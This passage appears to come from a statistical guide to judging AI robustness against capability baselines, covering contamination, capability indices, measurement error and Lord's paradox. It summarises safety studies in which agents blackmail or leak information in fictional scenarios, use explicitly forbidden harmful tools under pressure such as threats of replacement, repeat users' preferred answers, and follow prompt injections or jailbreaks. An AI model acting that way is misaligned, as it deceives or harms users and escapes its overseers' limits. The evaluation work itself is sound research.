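Pre-training is the first stage of training, usually on a large general dataset. Whether to include pre-trained models in the reference group matters more for some stressors than others. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) fitted a baseline to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared 55 pre-trained, fine-tuned models with it. On the rebuilt pictures, none of the pre-trained models had effective robustness above +1.8 points, including a billion-parameter model trained on two billion pictures with text. On sketches, some of the same models had substantial effective robustness.

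Their explanation is that pre-training helps a model to extrapolate to inputs unlike anything in its fine-tuning data, but does not correct biases in that data. They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. The final weights have two parts:

final weights = weights set by the fine-tuning data + the part of the starting weights that this data cannot affect.

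If every fine-tuning picture shows a daytime scene, the data contains no information about darkness, so the model can keep what it learned about darkness in pre-training. But if the data contains a spurious cue, such as the indoor background in most cat pictures, fine-tuning teaches the model to rely on that cue whatever it learned before.

Experiments on altered ImageNet pictures were consistent with this. Pre-training gave substantial effective robustness when the stressed pictures had a new colour tint or were upside down. It gave almost none when the tint was correlated with particular categories during training but not under stress, or when only the category frequencies changed.

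Adding pre-trained models to the reference group would therefore raise the baseline for sketches much more than for the rebuilt pictures. A new pre-trained model might then look ordinary on sketches, although it would have looked exceptional compared with models trained from scratch.

### Language models without a common training set

Evaluators have no set of language models comparable to the 78 classifiers, which were all trained from scratch on the same pictures. Developers often keep their training data private, so an evaluator can't build the clean tests that Shi and colleagues' method requires. The line for the ten agents in the APEX-Agents comparison was an average over whatever mix of training methods their several developers used.

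One response is to report several baselines. *VanillaBench* (2026) does this to measure how much ordinary accuracy image classifiers lose when they are trained to resist attacks. It compares each classifier with the best ordinary model, the median of the top ten, the median of all ordinary models, models from the same year and models with the same architecture. The same-year comparison accounts for general progress, and the same-architecture comparison isolates the effect of the training method.

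An evaluator of language models could similarly fit one line to models from the same year, another to open-weight models of similar size and a third to the developer's own earlier models, if there are enough of each. A residual that is positive against all three groups is better evidence of robustness than a larger one that appears against only one. If the sign differs between groups, the evaluator should state which group each result is based on.

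### Clean tests that models have already seen

A language model may also have met the clean test's questions and answers in training, which researchers call contamination. If a model would normally answer a share *c* of the questions correctly and has memorised the answers to a share *q*, its clean score becomes

*c* + *q* × (1 − *c*),

assuming that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest.

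Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions without having seen them and would score 70% under stress, but it has memorised the answers to 15% of the questions. Its clean score rises to 83%. If the stressor alters the questions enough that the memorised answers no longer help, its stressed score stays at 70% and its drop grows from 10 points to 13. A baseline that has a slope of 1 on the logit scale and passes through 80% clean and 70% stressed predicts a stressed score of 74.0% for a clean score of 83%. The model therefore has a residual of −4.0 points and looks fragile only because it has seen the test.

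If the model still recognises the questions under stress, it scores 74.5% and its residual becomes +0.5 points. If instead all the reference models have seen the test and the new one has not, the baseline is too low and the new model looks robust, with a residual of +4.3 points on the same numbers.

The formula also shows that a leak raises weaker models' scores more. Memorising 15% of the answers adds 6 points to a score of 60% but only 1.5 points to a score of 90%. Contamination can therefore change the slope of the line even if every reference model has seen the same questions.

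### New questions and leaked ones

The most direct check is to write new questions of the same difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, to match the public GSM8K test. Other annotators who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. Annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was probably no harder. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests.

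Some of the models of that time scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models scored about the same on both. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests that memorisation explains part of the gap. These losses occurred without any stressor, but an evaluator who used GSM8K as the clean test and reworded or newly written problems as the stressed test could have mistaken the losses for fragility.

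Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept test questions out of the training data for that model alone. They suggest that the strongest models may also have seen the problems but could solve new ones anyway, which fits the smaller gain the formula gives for high scores.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that searches huge text collections for exact matches. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages, it flagged 27.7% of the questions in MMLU and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science test. It flagged about 17 times as many ARC-Challenge questions there as in the Pile, an older collection. A baseline that combines older and newer models may therefore include models with different levels of exposure to the test questions.

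Finding a question in a text collection doesn't show that a particular model memorised it. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, flagged only 13.8% of a sample of 513 MMLU questions and estimated that contamination added 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject. When they asked six leading models to fill in hidden words or answer options, 72.5% of the questions produced signs of memorisation. But a model can sometimes guess a missing option from the pattern of the others.

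*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied a similar gap-filling test to newly generated problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 filled the gaps much less often than on existing benchmarks, although the researchers suspect that patterns in some problems still helped. However, *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests models on newly published text, warns that a recent publication date alone doesn't make a test clean. For example, a new web page can copy an old one.

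When an evaluator can write new questions, the safest design is to use them for both scores, applying the stressor to the same questions. When only an old test is available, the way the evaluator treats leaked questions can change the scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which have had only the first stage of training, could reproduce complete questions and answers from tests. Giving no credit for these questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

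For a residual, giving no credit for leaked questions can overcorrect. The clean score of the model that had memorised 15% of the answers would fall from 83% to 68%, below the 70% it scores under stress, so the model would seem to improve when stressed. Removing the leaked questions from both tests would give a clean score of 80% and a stressed score of 70%, which are its true scores if the leaked questions are typical of the rest.

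## Controlling for a general capability score

Leaked questions, a small number of tasks or a deliberately weakened model can distort the clean score on a single test. An evaluator can depend less on one test by adjusting for a capability index, a single number that summarises a model's results on many ability tests. If a model has memorised the answers to one of twelve tests, its index rises much less than its score on that test.

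Some stress tests also have no useful clean score. For example, a test that counts how often an agent resorts to blackmail in a fictional scenario has no ordinary version that measures ability.

### What a broader control changes

Adjusting for a general capability index compares a model with others of the same general ability, while adjusting for the clean score compares it with others that do equally well on the same task without stress. The two adjustments can give different results.

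Suppose models with an index of 50 typically handle 75% of airline requests when their tools work and 65% when their tools are faulty. Models that handle 90% with working tools typically handle 80% with faulty ones. A developer trains a model with an index of 50 specifically on airline requests, and it handles 90% with working tools and 80% with faulty ones. Its residual with faulty tools is zero when predicted from its score with working tools, and +15 points when predicted from its index. Those 15 points come from its skill with airline requests, not from an unusual ability to cope with faults.

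An evaluator who has both numbers can use both as predictors:

expected stressed score = *a* + *b* × clean score + *d* × index.

The coefficient *d* then shows whether generally capable models hold up better than others with the same clean score.

### Principal-component scores

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known paper to use a capability index as a control. It examines which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, because a developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores on such a benchmark as progress on safety. The method has five steps.

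1. Collect the models' scores on several ability tests. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 tests, including MMLU and GSM8K.
2. Standardise the scores on each test by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that every test has the same spread.
3. Find the first principal component. This is the set of weights, with squares adding up to 1, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible.
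4. Multiply each model's standardised scores by these weights and add them up. The total is its capability score.
5. Rank the models by capability score and by safety score, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

If all 12 weights were equal, each would be 1 ÷ √12, or about 0.29. A model one standard deviation above average on every test would then have a capability score of about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, equivalent to 1.4 standard deviations above average on every test. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a tiny model, scored −7.56, equivalent to 2.2 standard deviations below average.

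The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores, almost entirely because the tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. If every pair of the 12 tests had exactly that correlation, the component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675) ÷ 12, or 70%. A group that includes both very small and very large models will tend to produce correlations like these, so the 70.8% figure is weak evidence of a single underlying ability.

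The safety benchmarks differed widely in how strongly they correlated with the capability score. ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, correlated at 0.82, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, at 0.81. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of two American college entrance exams. They treat anything below 0.40 as low.

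Their sycophancy test, which measures how often a model repeats the answer a user prefers, comes close to a robustness test. The user's stated opinion is a stressor because it changes the prompt without changing the right answer. The correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy was −0.67, so the more capable chat models of that time tended to repeat the user's preferred answer more often. For robustness to attacks on images, the team studied 63 adversarially trained classifiers and used ImageNet accuracy as the only measure of capability, so the method again relies on a clean score from one test.

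These correlations describe benchmarks as a whole, so they don't show which models did better than expected. An evaluator has to fit a baseline function that predicts stressed scores from capability scores, then calculate each model's residual. These residuals may be large even when the correlation is high. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance in stressed scores unexplained, so if those scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the residuals will have a standard deviation of 9 points.

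A rank correlation also ignores the size of the effect. It can be 0.8 whether stressed scores rise by 2 points or 40 between the weakest and strongest models. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. Random scores, for example, would have a correlation of about zero with capability.

### Partial rank correlation, step by step

A partial correlation shows whether two measures are still correlated after removing the effect of capability on both. Using ranks instead of scores reduces the influence of extreme values. It also avoids the choice between percentages and logits, since both put the models in the same order.

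The table shows five invented models. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the lowest score.

| Model | Capability index | Score with faulty tools | Attacks resisted | Residual rank, faulty tools | Residual rank, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (1) | 35% (2) | 52% (2) | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| B | 50 (2) | 30% (1) | 48% (1) | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| C | 60 (3) | 55% (4) | 60% (3) | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| D | 70 (4) | 45% (3) | 75% (5) | −0.8 | +1.2 |
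| E | 80 (5) | 60% (5) | 70% (4) | +0.4 | −0.6 |

1. Rank the models on all three measures. The correlation between the ranks for faulty tools and for attacks is 0.70, which suggests that models robust to one stressor are robust to the other.
2. Fit a line that predicts each of these ranks from the capability rank. Here the two lines happen to be the same: expected rank = 0.6 + 0.8 × capability rank.
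3. Subtract the expected rank from the actual one. Model A has an expected rank of 1.4 and an actual rank of 2 on both measures, so both its residuals are +0.6.
4. Rank the residuals in each column and correlate those ranks. The result is 0.30, so most of the original association came from capability.

Some researchers correlate the residuals directly instead of ranking them again, which would give 0.17 here. Either figure describes the relationship between two tests, while the residuals from step 3 are the adjusted results for individual models. Those residuals are measured in ranks, so they don't show how many points a model gained or lost.

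### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

In July 2026, researchers used partial rank correlations to test whether one agent-safety benchmark can stand in for another when a developer is choosing a model. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from nine developers on four benchmarks:

- R-Judge asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe.
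- InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the results of its tools.
- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models completed it, too few to draw conclusions.

Their capability index was the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They ran both tests themselves under the same conditions for every model. They then compared the index with three outcomes measured outside the four benchmarks. They measured task success on 40 customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to tau-bench. Misalignment safety was the share of 100 decisions, all in fictional scenarios, in which a model avoided blackmail or leaking information. Jailbreak safety measured how well a model refused harmful requests wrapped in three published jailbreaks,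 which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Measure | Task success | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, share of safe records recognised, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy, adjusted | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
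| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

More capable models completed more tasks but tended to behave worse in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. Controlling for capability would therefore raise a strong model's expected score for task completion and lower its expected score for behavior in those scenarios. The two correlations clearly differed, although the negative one alone was not distinguishable from zero.

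After adjustment, none of the three widely run safety benchmarks had a detectable association with task success. But a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.62 or more. The study could easily have missed moderate associations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have ruled them out.

The clearest adjusted association was between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, at +0.72. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement does not show that AgentHarm measures safety in general. The estimate is also uncertain. Resampling the developers gave a range of +0.17 to +0.97, which extended below zero when the team assumed high AgentHarm safety for two models with no valid result.

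Small groups of models had given misleading results earlier in the project. With seven models, recognising safe records on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out one developer's models changed the 18-model correlation to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

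The effect of controlling for capability also depends on the metric. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. F1 correlated with MMLU accuracy at +0.76, while the share of safe records recognised correlated at only +0.16. Controlling for capability would therefore change a ranking based on F1 much more than one based on safe records recognised, although both metrics come from the same answers.

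### The same index with more models

Wang and colleagues later extended two of the outcomes to about 40 models from 12 developers. The correlation between capability and misalignment safety weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, and among the 19 new models alone it was +0.07. The change had a range of −0.25 to +0.78, so the data don't establish that newer models behave differently. Even so, a baseline fitted to the original 21 models would have predicted the others poorly.

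The pattern also varied by developer. Among OpenAI's eight models, the more capable ones tended to have higher misalignment safety (a correlation of +0.59), while among Mistral's four the correlation was −1.00. Groups this small can produce extreme correlations by chance, but models with similar capability indices clearly differed. DeepSeek-V3 avoided blackmail and leaking in only 19% of decisions, while o3-mini, with about the same index, did so in 99%. Fitting one line to all the models would count these differences as robustness, when they may reflect each developer's approach to safety training.

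### Choosing a capability index

Evaluators have several indices to choose from, and each leaves something different in the residual.

| Control | How it is calculated | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Static-knowledge composite, as used by Wang and colleagues | Average of standardised scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA | Leaves out tool use and planning |
| First principal component, as used by Ren and colleagues | Weighted total of standardised scores on many tests | Changes when models or tests are added |
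| Epoch Capabilities Index | Estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model from many published results | Models may have taken different tests |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Weighted average over a set of tests | The set of tests changes between versions |
| Arena rating | Rating calculated from users' votes between two anonymous answers | Includes style and other things users like |

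A composite that an evaluator measures directly is the easiest to check. In Wang and colleagues' data, MMLU was much more closely related to the other measures when they ran the test themselves than when they used scores reported by developers. But a few knowledge tests cover only a narrow range of an agent's abilities. Wang and colleagues' composite had a correlation of +0.60 with task success, so it accounted for only about 36% of the variation in the models' ranks. Much of the remaining 64% may reflect skill at using tools and following long procedures. If two robustness tests both require that skill, their scores can have a positive partial correlation even when robustness to one stressor is unrelated to robustness to the other.

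The team considered adding a benchmark for calling software functions but found that it rewarded strict syntax. Syntax can also affect the stress test. On InjecAgent, the share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%, and more capable models tended to produce more of them. Llama 3.1 8B resisted 32% of attacks when the team counted only usable outputs. Counting unusable outputs as successful attacks lowered the figure to 12%, and counting them as safe raised it to 74%.

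Indices such as those from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, draw on more kinds of ability. Xu and colleagues used the Artificial Analysis index to compare ten agents. Artificial Analysis revises the test set as models improve, so scores from different versions are not interchangeable. Suppose a new version lowers every model's index by 10 points, and a baseline fitted to the old version predicts that the stressed score rises by 0.8 points for each index point. A model measured only on the new version would get an expected score 8 points too low and would look 8 points more robust than it is. Evaluators should record the version and date, and take every model's index from the same version.

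A model's principal-component score can change even when the tests stay the same. Adding weaker models to the group lowers the group's average, which raises the standardised scores of the existing models. An evaluator should save the averages, standard deviations and weights from the original reference models and apply them unchanged to a new model.

Arena ratings cover a wide range of requests, but they measure what people prefer. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between these ratings and the capability score, lower than for many of the safety benchmarks. If voters mark down refusals, the ratings may also reflect some of the behaviour that a safety test is meant to measure. Adjusting for the ratings would then remove part of the effect of interest.

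### When the index and the outcome overlap

If a capability index includes the stress test's own clean tasks, or very similar ones, controlling for it partly means comparing the test with itself. The simplest remedy is to recalculate the index without those tasks, which is possible only if its publisher releases results for individual tasks.

Overlap can also come from how an outcome is scored. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. On MMLU, one measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 0.955 because it also rewards correct answers. A stressed score has the same problem if it gives credit for solving the task as well as for coping with the stressor.

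Low ability can also look like safety. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models in the main comparison and the second-lowest reported GPQA score, so some of its apparent safety may be inability to carry out the tasks. Controlling for a capability index can remove the average effect of this across models, but telling whether a particular model refused or failed requires recording the two outcomes separately.

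### Safety under operational pressure

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to design a test in which ability would not affect the outcome. They gave agents a task and two simulated tools for completing it, one permitted and one explicitly forbidden because of its harmful consequences. The permitted tool always returned an error, while the forbidden one needed no input, so almost any model able to call a tool could misuse it. The scenarios covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources.

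The agents then received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. One set brought a deadline closer, and others threatened financial losses or the agent's replacement. Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% by the end. Pressure may not account for the whole increase, because a full run could last 156 turns, compared with 12 without pressure, so agents also had more opportunities to choose the forbidden tool.

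The models' Arena ratings, a measure of general capability, had only a weak correlation of about 0.10 with their behaviour under pressure. Twelve models are too few to support Sehwag and colleagues' conclusion that capability and safety are largely separate, because the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.10 in a group that size is roughly −0.50 to +0.64. The direction of the correlation is also unclear, because the text describes a correlation with safe behaviour and the graph's caption describes one with harmful behaviour.

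The correlation also uses each model's result under pressure, not how much pressure changed it. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.7% of scenarios without pressure and 77.8% with it, while Qwen 3 8B went from 57.8% to 75.2%. Their rates under pressure are similar, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose by 74.1 percentage points and Qwen's by 17.4. An evaluator testing whether more capable models withstand pressure better should include both the rate without pressure and the capability index in the baseline.

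### Differences between models and within them

When researchers test each model in several languages, a correlation between capability and robustness across all the results mixes two possible effects. More capable models may resist more attacks, and a given model may resist more attacks in the languages it handles best. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides data that make it possible to separate the two.

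One study tested ten leading models with 450 jailbreak prompts for each of ten countries, written in the local language and based on local crimes, institutions and conflicts. It also gave every model the same 500 MMLU questions in each language. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, MMLU accuracy correlated at −0.47 with attack success. This seems to suggest that better language ability protects a model.

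To look within models, they removed the average for each model and each language from both measures. For one combination, the calculation is

residual = result − model's average − language's average + overall average.

Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, had an attack success rate of 74.2% in Korean. Its average over all languages was 50.0%, the average for Korean over all models was 52.8%, and the overall average was 44.8%. Its expected rate in Korean was therefore 50.0 + 52.8 − 44.8, or 58.0%, and its residual was +16.2 points. Residuals for MMLU accuracy, calculated the same way, had a correlation of −0.03 with those for attack success, so models were not noticeably easier to attack in the languages where they did unusually badly on MMLU.

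The original correlation came mostly from differences between models. Average attack success ranged from 2.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3, a gap that could reflect the developers' safety training as much as the models' ability. There were 100 data points but only ten models to compare, so a baseline that treated all 100 points as independent would look far more precise than it is.

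The within-model result doesn't rule out an effect of capability, because subtracting each model's average removes most of the differences in capability between models. The remaining variation was small, with average MMLU accuracy ranging from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English. A single score from 500 questions has a margin of error of about three points. Using the same questions in every language cancels some of this noise, but the rest could hide a weak relationship.

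Choi and colleagues also measured how often models noticed a cultural mistake buried in an ordinary request, such as plans to throw away bread in Türkiye, where many people consider this disrespectful. The same adjustment reduced the correlation with MMLU accuracy from +0.84 to +0.23 but didn't eliminate it, so models may notice slightly more in the languages they handle best. But the prompts differed between countries, so the study can't separate the effect of a language from that of the country and its prompts.

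## Measurement error and small samples of models

The adjustments so far treat a model's clean score or capability index as its true ability, but both are estimates. Xu and colleagues' comparison of agents used 25 clean runs per model and benchmark. If a model has a 64% chance of solving each of 25 tasks, the standard error of its score, the typical distance between the score and its long-run average, is √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 25), or 9.6 percentage points. A second test of the same size could easily give 55% or 74%.

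Some of this noise comes from the agents themselves. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that runs of the same agent on the same task often diverge within the first few per cent of their tokens, and that these small differences grow into different strategies. Averaging over runs helps, but can take many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents on one task, estimates that detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and that telling apart two agents that use the same model takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

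Extra runs also don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. If half of the variance in the 64% score comes from which 25 tasks the evaluator picked, running each task ten times lowers the standard error from 9.6 points to 7.1, and further runs cannot lower it below 6.8.

### How noise tilts the baseline

Noise in the stressed score scatters models around the baseline but does not change its slope on average. Noise in the clean score makes the baseline flatter. To see why, write a model's observed clean score in logits as *t* + *e*, where *t* is its true ability on the test and *e* is luck. Measurement reliability, written λ, is the share of the variance in the observed scores that comes from real differences between models:

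λ = variance of *t* ÷ (variance of *t* + variance of *e*).

Suppose the true relation is stressed logit = *a* + *b* × *t*. Least squares calculates the slope as the covariance of the clean and stressed scores, a measure of how much they vary together, divided by the variance of the clean scores. Luck on the clean test has nothing to do with the stressed score, so the covariance stays at *b* × variance of *t*. But luck does increase the variance of the clean scores, so

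fitted slope = *b* × variance of *t* ÷ (variance of *t* + variance of *e*) = λ × *b*.

For example, suppose the true slope is 1, so that stress lowers every model's score by the same number of logits, and the reliability is 0.8. A model whose ability is 1.5 logits above average will also be 1.5 logits above average under stress, but the fitted line, with its slope of 0.8, predicts only 1.2. The model gets a false residual of +0.3 logits, which is about 7 percentage points if the predicted score is near 50%. A model 1.5 logits below average gets a false residual of −0.3 logits, although it lost as much as the others.

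With a true slope of 1, and with *t* measured from the average, the expected residual for any model is

(1 − λ) × *t* − λ × *e*.

The first term raises the residuals of more able models, and the second lowers the residuals of models that were lucky on the clean test. The two cancel on average among models with the same observed score, so a plot of residuals against clean scores will not show the problem. The problem appears when an evaluator compares groups that differ in ability. If this year's models are 2 logits better than those of two years ago, a reliability of 0.8 makes them look 0.4 logits more robust than expected.

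Psychologists and epidemiologists make the same mistake when they control for something they have measured poorly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulated ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. The analysis controlled for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, instead of thermometer readings. Ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

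A larger sample makes false positives more likely, because the leftover effect of temperature is easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that, with a reliability of 0.8, a test intended to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 7% in a study of 30 cases with strong correlations and 25% in one of 30,000 cases with weak correlations. Studies of AI models are usually closer to 30 cases, so their significance tests are only slightly too lenient. But a small sample does not reduce the bias in each model's residual.

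The partial correlations used to compare safety benchmarks have this weakness too. Suppose two stress tests each have a correlation of 0.8 with true capability and nothing else in common. Controlling for a perfect index of capability would reduce the correlation between them from 0.64 to zero, but controlling for an index with a reliability of 0.8 would reduce it only to 0.26, which could be mistaken for a modest shared robustness trait.

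### Estimating and correcting for reliability

An evaluator who knows the reliability can divide the fitted slope by it. In the example above, 0.8 ÷ 0.8 gives the true slope of 1. When the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis with a range of assumed values. For the ten agents on APEX-Agents, the fitted slope of 0.69 would become 0.77 with a reliability of 0.9, and 1.16 with a reliability of 0.6. A reliability of 0.6 is about what 25 equally hard tasks would give for these models. The data therefore don't show whether stronger agents lost more logits (a slope below 1) or fewer (a slope above 1).

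The simplest way to estimate reliability is to give every model the clean test twice and correlate the scores. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes a related statistic for agents, the intraclass correlation, which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree. The evaluator must calculate this correlation across models to correct a baseline. A correlation calculated across tasks measures how consistently one agent solves the same tasks, and it can be high even when all the models are equally good.

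Reliability also depends on which models are in the group. Suppose each clean score has a standard error of 0.4 logits. If the models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, the reliability is 0.8. If the evaluator keeps only leading models, whose true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.4, reliability falls to 0.5 on the same test.

Correcting the slope stops the metric from overrating the robustness of more capable models. However, a model with a lucky clean score still gets a prediction that is too high, so it looks less robust than it is. Only more clean tasks or runs can fix this.

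### Drops that share the clean score's luck

Evaluators sometimes skip the baseline and correlate clean scores with drops to see whether better models lose more. Because the drop is calculated from the clean score, luck in the clean score affects both variables. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) explain this effect, called mathematical coupling, in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*. They mention trials of blood pressure drugs in which the patients with the highest initial readings seemed to benefit most, an association that disappeared with better analysis.

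In the extreme case, all the models are equally able and the stressor has no effect, so clean and stressed scores are independent draws with the same variance *v*. The covariance between the clean score and the drop is *v*, and the drop has a variance of 2*v*. The clean score and the drop therefore have a correlation of *v* ÷ √(*v* × 2*v*), or 0.71, from measurement error alone.

Regression to the mean produces the same pattern. The highest clean score probably reflects both ability and luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat on the stressed test. When clean and stressed scores have equal spreads and a correlation of *r*, the correlation between clean score and drop is √((1 − *r*) ÷ 2). Even when *r* is 0.9, this correlation is 0.22.

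In 1962, the statistician P. D. Oldham proposed correlating the drop with the average of the two scores instead. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correlation is zero exactly when the two sets of scores have the same standard deviation. In the APEX-Agents results, the ten agents' clean scores in logits have a correlation of +0.39 with their drops, which suggests that stronger agents lose more. Oldham's correlation is 0.00, because the clean and stressed scores both have a standard deviation of 0.76.

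Oldham's method can also mislead. Chiolero and colleagues point out that it measures the relation between change and the midpoint, not the starting value. If models truly differ in how much stress affects them, the stressed scores spread out, and the method can show a relation with ability where none exists. Goldsmith and colleagues add that a ceiling can shrink the spread.

An evaluator can do two clean runs, calculating the drop from one and using the other to measure ability, so that the same chance error doesn't affect both. The remaining noise then only weakens the correlation, provided the errors in the two runs are independent. A separate capability index works in a similar way, which supports Xu and colleagues' decision to compare degradation with an index rather than with their own clean scores.

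Dividing the drop in score by the clean score doesn't help. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, shows that the usual test for a relation between percentage change and starting value is also wrong. His alternative compares coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If clean scores average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and stressed scores average 48% with a standard deviation of 12 points, both coefficients are 0.25, so there is no sign that relative degradation depends on the clean score. Measurement error causes false positives in this test as well.

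### Lord's paradox

Drops and residuals can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same models. The statistician Frederic Lord described the problem in 1967 with an example about students' weights at the start and end of a year. *Lord's Paradox and two network meta-analysis models* (Tu and Hodges, 2025) recreates it with simulated data. The 100 women weigh 56.2 kg on average at the start and the 100 men 70.9 kg, and both averages change by less than 1 kg. Comparing the changes shows no difference between the sexes, but a regression that adjusts for starting weight estimates that men gained 3 kg more than women who started at the same weight.

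The analysts disagree because they use different slopes. Comparing changes fixes the slope at 1, while Tu and Hodges' regression estimated it at 0.77.

Suppose one developer's models average 1.4 logits on a clean test and 0.7 under stress, while another's average 0.4 and −0.1. Within each developer's models, the fitted slope is 0.6. The first developer's models lose 0.7 logits and the second's lose 0.5, so the first's look more fragile when judged by the drop. But with a slope of 0.6, their 1-logit lead on the clean test should shrink to 0.6 under stress, and it shrinks only to 0.8. Their residuals are therefore 0.2 logits higher, which makes them look more robust.

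Comparing drops is right if the true slope is 1 and noise has flattened it to 0.6, while comparing residuals is right if stronger models really do lose more logits. Eriksson and Häggström (2014) prove in *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* that both explanations can produce equivalent data, so one clean score and one stressed score per model are not enough to tell which explanation is true.

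They also show how misleading the adjustment can be. In their simulations, 105 children took a test twice, with no change in any child's ability. A trait that went with higher ability still seemed to predict improvement in more than 98% of 1,000 simulations. The expected size of this false effect is the strength of the trait's relation to ability multiplied by the share of noise in the first-test variance that the trait doesn't explain, which was half in these simulations.

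The evaluator can check this directly by running the clean test a second time and fitting the same line with that run in place of the stressed test. Neither run involved stress, so any difference between the two developers' residuals must be an artifact. If the slope within each developer's models is again 0.6, noise explains all of the flattening in the original comparison.

Even with perfect measurements, the choice between comparing drops and adjusting for the clean score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Target parameters and bias in non-causal change-score analyses with measurement errors* summarises an argument by the computer scientist Judea Pearl about direct and total effects. The distinction applies to robustness because a training method may change the drop both directly and indirectly, by raising the clean score. Comparing drops measures the total effect, while adjusting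 for the clean score aims to isolate the direct effect.

### How the cap biases a ratio

The downward bias that chance gives the capped ratio of Rabanser and colleagues is easy to approximate. The formula below is a new approximation, not one of their results. Suppose an agent attempts *n* tasks once in each condition, has the same chance *p* of solving every task, and is unaffected by the stressor. The uncapped ratio varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about √(2(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* × *p*)). If this variation follows a bell curve, replacing every value above 1 with 1 lowers the average by the standard deviation divided by √(2π). The result is

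expected capped ratio ≈ 1 − √((1 − *p*) ÷ (π × *n* × *p*)).

With 26 tasks, the number in the corrected airline set of tau-bench, the formula gives these values for a stressor that has no effect:

| Runs of each task in each condition | Agent with 50% accuracy | Agent with 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The approximation slightly overstates the bias. Adding up all possible pairs of scores gives about 0.90 and 0.95 for a single run.

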